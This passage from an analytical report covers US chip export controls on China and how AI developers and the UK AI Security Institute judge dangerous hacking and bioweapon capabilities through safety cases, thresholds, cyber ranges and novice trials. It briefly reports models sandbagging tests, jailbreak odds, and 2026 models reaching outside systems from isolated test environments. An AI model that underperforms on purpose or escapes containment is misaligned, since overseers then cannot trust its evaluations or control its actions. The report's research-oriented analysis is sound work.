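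China could still buy most other kinds of chipmaking equipment. According to Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*, congressional investigators found that Chinese firms legally spent $38 billion with the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The allies' restrictions also differed, so Japanese and Dutch companies could sell some tools that American companies could not.

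### Where China's chips came from in 2026

Huawei aimed to produce about 750,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that SMIC makes the chip without EUV lithography, gets far fewer good chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, and was unlikely to meet demand. By September Huawei had raised the price of a related chip by 60 per cent because of component shortages, according to Inc. Russia.

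Memory is another bottleneck. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly, and the 2024 rules restricted its sale to China. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that, as of November 2026, no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume. Huawei was selling chips with own-brand HBM but had not named the manufacturer.

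American policy loosened over the same period. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia was already selling a newer generation, so the new policy was close to the "couple of generations ahead" policy that Sullivan had abandoned.

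Licences did not reliably turn into deliveries. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes figures that a congressional committee released on 19 November 2026:

approved ÷ requested = 879,000 ÷ 3.4 million ≈ 26 per cent

By May, none of the H200s had arrived, and in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, but on 17 November it announced it had stopped shipping. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s at about $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales or one of the reports is wrong.

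Beijing itself had restricted imports of American chips to make technology companies buy Chinese processors. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

Some Chinese developers got better chips by other routes. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. Even if the finding is right, it does not show whether the developers used smuggled chips in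 China or rented chips abroad.

Renting was the larger gap in the limits. Data centres in South-East Asia bought American chips and rented Chinese companies access to them over the internet. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

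On 16 November the bureau moved to close this gap with a new rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere now need a licence for chips that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies. Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary for now, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. By the end of November, the rule was too new to have had much effect.

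### How far behind are the models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but this gap is only an indirect measure of China's lag because it compares open models with closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models, though its estimate covered only cyber tasks.

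Neither figure measures China's whole position. Some open models are American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. The British result covers two models in one field, which is relevant to military hacking but not to radar or logistics. Both figures also leave out models that developers have built but not released.

A lag in months can also mislead because the difference in capability it represents depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind can handle tasks only half as long. And a developer can close part of the gap by training on the answers of a rival's model, which requires access to that model but far fewer chips.

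The most important omission is the number of chips available to run models. Training one good model takes a large stock of chips, but a country needs many more to run it for millions of users, or to run thousands of copies as programmers or researchers. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ tenfold in how much work those models do.

### A delay, or a reason to build?

The congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, has argued that total computing power matters more than the quality of any one chip. In a July 2025 letter, covered in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he compared about 200,000 Huawei processors expected from SMIC that year with more than 14 million that American companies planned to deploy:

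200,000 ÷ 14 million ≈ 1.4 per cent

Even Huawei's target of 750,000 for 2026 would be about 5 per cent of that American figure. Moolenaar was campaigning for tighter controls, and his comparison left out imported and rented chips and counted strong and weak processors equally. A better count could make the gap several times smaller but would not close it. People who want more chips also act as though the shortage is real. Huawei's customers paid higher prices, and Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

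Moolenaar also credited the controls with slowing Huawei. In Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he argued that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally, through shell companies, from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He also argued that Huawei's next chip, made entirely in China, would be worse.

The opposing case is that the controls created customers for Chinese chips. Before 2022, Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. By April 2026 DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model for them, and Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow by 60 per cent that year. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that some American officials had come to agree, and hoped that selling China the H200, but not newer chips, would slow its drive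 for independence.

American licences cannot make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia again if the Chinese government blocks H200s to protect Huawei. China's drive for independence in chips also began before the controls of October 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and SMIC already had a 7-nanometre chip when the controls began. The controls probably made the effort larger and more urgent, but nobody can show how much sooner it will succeed because of them.

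Chinese chips have also only partly replaced Nvidia's. Inc. Russia notes that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained mainly on Nvidia chips in 2026 and used Chinese ones mostly to run finished models. Sullivan's own example of a successful control is similarly ambiguous. He said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into its weapons, which was a real handicap but also meant that Russia had found a substitute.

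Supporters of both cases can agree that China has fewer advanced chips today than it would have had without controls, but they disagree about the 2030s. If Chinese factories then make good chips in large numbers years earlier than they would have without controls, the United States will have gained a larger lead now but be left with a smaller one later. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what the United States does while its lead is larger. In their statements about the controls, officials did not set a goal to reach before China catches up.

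### Evidence that would settle it

Outsiders most need to know the yield on large AI chips, which is the share that work. China's output depends on the yield, the number of wafers, and how many chips fit on each. If the yield rose from 20 to 60 per cent, SMIC could triple its output without buying another machine, provided that Huawei could find enough memory. A steady rise would support the substitution case. If yields stay low after several more years of practice, the lack of EUV is a lasting limit. Independent laboratories can measure the size and speed of chips on sale, but only SMIC and Huawei know the yield.

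The second missing figure is China's total stock of computing power, divided into domestic, imported, smuggled and rented chips. The November rule may help to show how much that stock matters. If rented computing is a quarter of the total and the rule removes all of it, Chinese companies would need to expand the rest by a third to get back to where they were:

0.25 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.33

If Chinese models fall further behind American ones during 2027, a lack of computing power was probably holding them back. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers may have found other chips, or better methods may matter more than computing power. The test is imperfect because American developers may speed up or slow down for reasons of their own.

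Neither figure would show whether the controls have achieved their military aim. An army that wants to analyse radar signals or plan supply routes may need only a few thousand chips, well under 1 per cent of Huawei's target for 2026. China could reserve that many from its own production, and could run a downloaded model on them, even while its companies go short. The controls would restrict the army more if it needed to train its own frontier models or run them on a very large scale. Purchasing records showing which chips Chinese military units asked for and which they received would be better evidence than any benchmark. So would captured or exported equipment that engineers could take apart, as TechInsights did with the phone.

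## Do safety tests and practical skill mark real thresholds in AI?

The United States restricts chip sales to keep a rival short of computing power. When AI developers release a model without stronger safeguards because it tested below a capability threshold, they rely on a different shortage, the model's own lack of ability. Unlike most benchmark forecasts, this is a barrier assumption in the strict sense.

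### The inability argument

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to AI and describes four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause one and relies on restrictions such as monitoring to prevent it. A trustworthiness argument rests on evidence that the model behaves well even when it could do harm, and a deference argument rests on the judgement of other AI systems that people have good reason to trust.

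Inability is the simplest of these to understand, but it has three demanding conditions.

Testers can't safely ask a model to help build a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar abilities. The argument works only if a model that fails the proxy would also fail at the real task. Stark's 75-foot minimum failed this condition because it used American and British torpedoes as a proxy for Japanese ones. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through the argument for hacking. They ask, for example, whether a person without technical training could use the model to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, which means that testers must first measure how well apprentices perform. They also warn that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly.

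Testers also have to try hard to draw out what the model can do, because it may fail only because they prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools. Clymer and colleagues want testers to train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. Even then, testers may miss an ability if the model would have solved the task in a way the demonstrations do not cover. Goemans and colleagues note that a model could also do badly on purpose, which is called "sandbagging", although they thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it.

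Finally, the model has to fail by a wide margin, because after its release users will find better prompts and connect it to software the testers never tried. Testers can estimate the margin by setting easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that manages only the easiest version is further from causing harm than one that fails only at the last step of the full task.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in such an argument as true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose that an argument depends on five claims and that the developer is 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

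0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. An argument with a 23 per cent chance of containing a false step cannot by itself show that the risk is that low. The model's chance of causing a disaster may still be lower than 23 per cent, because a model can be harmless even if the argument that it is harmless is wrong.

Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as strong when the margin is wide but weak for very powerful systems, since a model that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability early on and need other arguments later. On both accounts, inability is a delay barrier, which is useful only if developers build the other safeguards in the meantime.

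The guide *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still includes the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, but supports this claim with evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests. This blurs the distinction between refusal and inability, because a model may be able to do what it refuses to do.

### When developers could no longer rule a danger out

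Anthropic reached the limits of the inability argument in May 2025. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make biological or similar weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model.)

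This shifted the burden of proof. Under the inability argument, a developer adds safeguards once it knows that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic added them because it could no longer show that the model was safe without them. Ingersoll's letter of June 1941 had shifted the burden in the same way for torpedoes, though the navy did not act on the doubt it raised.

In 2026 Anthropic reduced the role of fixed thresholds. Its revised policy puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of the company's tests. The blogger thezvi had already complained in February, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the company's process "is breaking down", though he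 agreed with its decision to release Opus 4.6.

Developers also assess one model by comparing it with another. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automating AI research because the model scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves work and is reasonable if the assessment of Mythos 5 was right. Otherwise, Anthropic may have repeated the error for Sonnet 5, much as an army repeats a mistake when each headquarters adopts the assumptions of the one above.

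### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI sorts its models by how much harm they could do through hacking. A "High" model could give meaningful help with real attacks. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement |
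|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Below High |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High, but later models would soon cross it |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Possibly Critical |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |

OpenAI stated that GPT-5-Codex did not reach the High threshold. Two months later, it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less cautious, saying that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). The end of the barrier is therefore hard to date, because OpenAI stopped relying on its models' inability to reach the threshold in February, which may have been before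 any of them could.

The evidence for Critical was more direct. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In other tests, experts watched it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a company may like to advertise a powerful product, but the Critical designation also obliged OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict who could use the model's hacking skills.

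OpenAI's assumption did not fail by the definition used for rivers and ore. In November, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold. They may have done so within three months, and OpenAI had safeguards ready. The French staff would have done much better in 1940 if they had likewise expected the Germans to cross the Meuse soon and prepared for it. OpenAI did not say when its models would cross the threshold, so no ratio can be calculated.

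OpenAI now has to rely on control and trustworthiness. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone tried ten different prompts and each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's other filters and avoid losing the account. The figure shows why the company did not rely on refusals alone when it released Astra more widely. Restrictions can fail too. In 2026, models under test reached outside systems from environments that had seemed sufficiently isolated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of the company's reasons for strengthening containment.

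### How fast the margin shrinks

A developer that relies on a margin needs to know how long it will last. AISI has tried to measure this for hacking by adapting METR's time horizon. Its version uses the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent.

In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The difference between the estimates is large over a year:

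growth at one doubling every 8 months = 2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

growth at one doubling every 4.7 months = 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes at this level of reliability. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 23 months on the faster trend. By May 2026, about eight months after the release, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, every time. This comparison exaggerates the speed if Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its day, and six tasks is a very small sample. AISI does not know whether the two models mark a new trend.

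AISI's method probably understates what models can do because it caps the amount of text a model may process on each task. The cap lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length. However, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

AISI also has two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, which takes 32 steps, two years after the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed that range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. The later version was also the first model to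 complete the second range, in three of ten attempts.

These results help to explain why a margin can disappear suddenly. If every step were equally hard and a model could not retry, then:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing each step)³²

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A model that completes each step 90 per cent of the time would fail all ten of its attempts at the full attack about 70 per cent of the time. Testers who counted only finished attacks would probably conclude that it was far from dangerous, even though a small improvement at each step would let it succeed regularly. These numbers are only illustrative, because models can retry and some steps are much harder than others. AISI also records the average number of steps each model completes, which gives a much better warning.

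The ranges are easier than most real targets because the networks are small, the model starts with access to them, and nobody defends them. AISI has shown that models can cross what army engineers would call an uncovered obstacle. It is adding active defences to its tests, but the results it published in May do not show how a model would do against a security team trying to stop it.

### The case for practical skill

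Unlike hacking, which takes place entirely on computers, making a biological weapon requires laboratory work. The skill involved is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Many scholars think the need for this skill protects the public better than secrecy does.

The argument comes partly from the history of the atomic bomb. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing bombs, the skill could die out, and nuclear weapons would become partly "uninvented". Engineers could reinvent them, but would need more than documents to do it. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers, who had learned much of their judgement from older colleagues and from nuclear tests.

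Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar case in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Living organisms are sensitive to small differences in handling, so experience matters even more. She found that large state programmes often got poor results for their money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had funds and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its biological attacks failed. That failure did not stop it from later killing more than a dozen people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon.

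Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire laboratory skill from mentors and through touch and sight, which a model trained on text never experiences. Revill and Jefferson think that information technology had already weakened parts of the barrier posed by the need for such skill. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers this barrier further or only makes written knowledge easier to find. Past programmes cannot settle this question, because none had access to a modern AI model.

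### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The other could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled stages in producing a virus.

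Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, or 5.2 per cent, and so did five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 per cent. The researchers had asked experts and superforecasters for predictions in a companion study:

| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 27% | 12% | 2.25 |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices with AI would succeed, but they may have been right about how much AI helps. So few people finished that the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25. The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

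Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the data, it carries less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

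Some details support the tacit-knowledge view. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. But novices did far better than expected at growing living cells, a task that people had thought would depend heavily on hands-on skill. More than half of the novices managed it without AI.

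Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another reason to doubt that missing skill explains the result. Their team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, reread the conversations and notebooks of the people with AI for one of the tasks. The original count suggested that 56 of them had chosen the right materials and only 12 had finished, so most seemed to have failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that many had actually used the wrong materials or the wrong approach, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had a workable plan:

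success at the hands-on stage, original count = 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 per cent

success at the hands-on stage, new count = 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 per cent

The 29 may have been more careful workers than the others, in which case better advice would not have raised everyone's success to 41 per cent. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Part of the apparent skill barrier therefore came from faults in the models of mid-2025, and developers can correct such faults much faster than novices can gain experience.

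### Experts, written tests and the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for a study published in July 2025. The median expert put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Most experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to tests that the institute ran with SecureBio.

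As in other AI forecasts, experts underestimated how soon a model would pass the written test and overestimated what novices would achieve with such models in a laboratory. The rise to 1.5 per cent is therefore hard to interpret. If the experts assumed that a model with such a score could guide a novice through laboratory work, the trial is a reason to lower the figure, at least for 2025 models.

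Britain's AISI reached a more worrying conclusion than Hong and colleagues. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone. The two findings are compatible, since writing a plan is only the first step. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. But some novices in the trial succeeded without AI, so success alone does not show how much AI helped.

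Models also have trouble with the judgement that experienced scientists exercise between experiments. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met only about 41 per cent of the scoring criteria, which the start-up's team based on what the laboratory had decided. A good scientist might have chosen differently from the laboratory, and each model had one attempt at only 20 tasks. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the necessary knowledge, so the low scores partly reflect a failure to draw out an ability. A safety tester who took them as proof of inability would be making the mistake that Clymer and colleagues describe.

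### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded group would need to develop a new weapon.

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as past CB-1, so it no longer relied on their inability to help with known weapons. It has continued to place them below CB-2, but with less and less confidence. In June it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" for Claude Mythos 5, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

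The CB-1 finding concerns different people and models from the trial, in which AI gave novices little measurable help, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. CB-1 covers people with a basic technical background, who know more than most of the trial's participants did, and Mythos 5 is about a year newer than the models used in the trial. Anthropic also treats a model as past a threshold unless it is confident the model falls below it, whereas Hong and colleagues needed positive evidence of an effect before reporting one. Neither has shown that a person with a 2026 model can make a weapon, and nobody could ethically test this.

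The CB-2 finding has its own weaknesses. MCNAIR notes in an independent review that it depends heavily on tests that take human experts a lot of work. Such tests are probably better than automated ones, but they are slow to repeat when a company releases a new model every month or two. The threshold has also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but if the new standard is harder to reach, some models that fall short of it might have crossed the old one.

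### Fallen, standing and untested

The barriers were in very different states by November 2026:

| Supposed limit | State | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot attack a whole network by itself | Fallen for small, undefended networks | AISI's ranges |
| AI cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software | Fallen | OpenAI's own tests of Astra |
| AI cannot beat an active security team | Untested in AISI's published ranges | – |
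| AI cannot improve a novice's written plans | Fallen | AISI's comparison with the internet |
| AI cannot get a novice through the laboratory work | Mostly held in 2025, untested with 2026 models | Hong and colleagues' trial |
| AI cannot replace rare weapons experts | Standing, with falling confidence | Anthropic's judgement |
| AI cannot replace AI researchers | Standing | Anthropic's judgement |

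The last limit looks firmer than the one before it. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, and in September it made a similar judgement about Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the work behind those judgements.

The public depends more on laboratory skill than on any other barrier, yet the evidence about it is the most out of date. Governments have begun to add other defences. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A new trial would show how much time there is to build such defences, but it would have to be much larger than the last one. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in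 each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also need to finish quickly, since the models in the 2025 trial were already out of date when its results appeared six months later.
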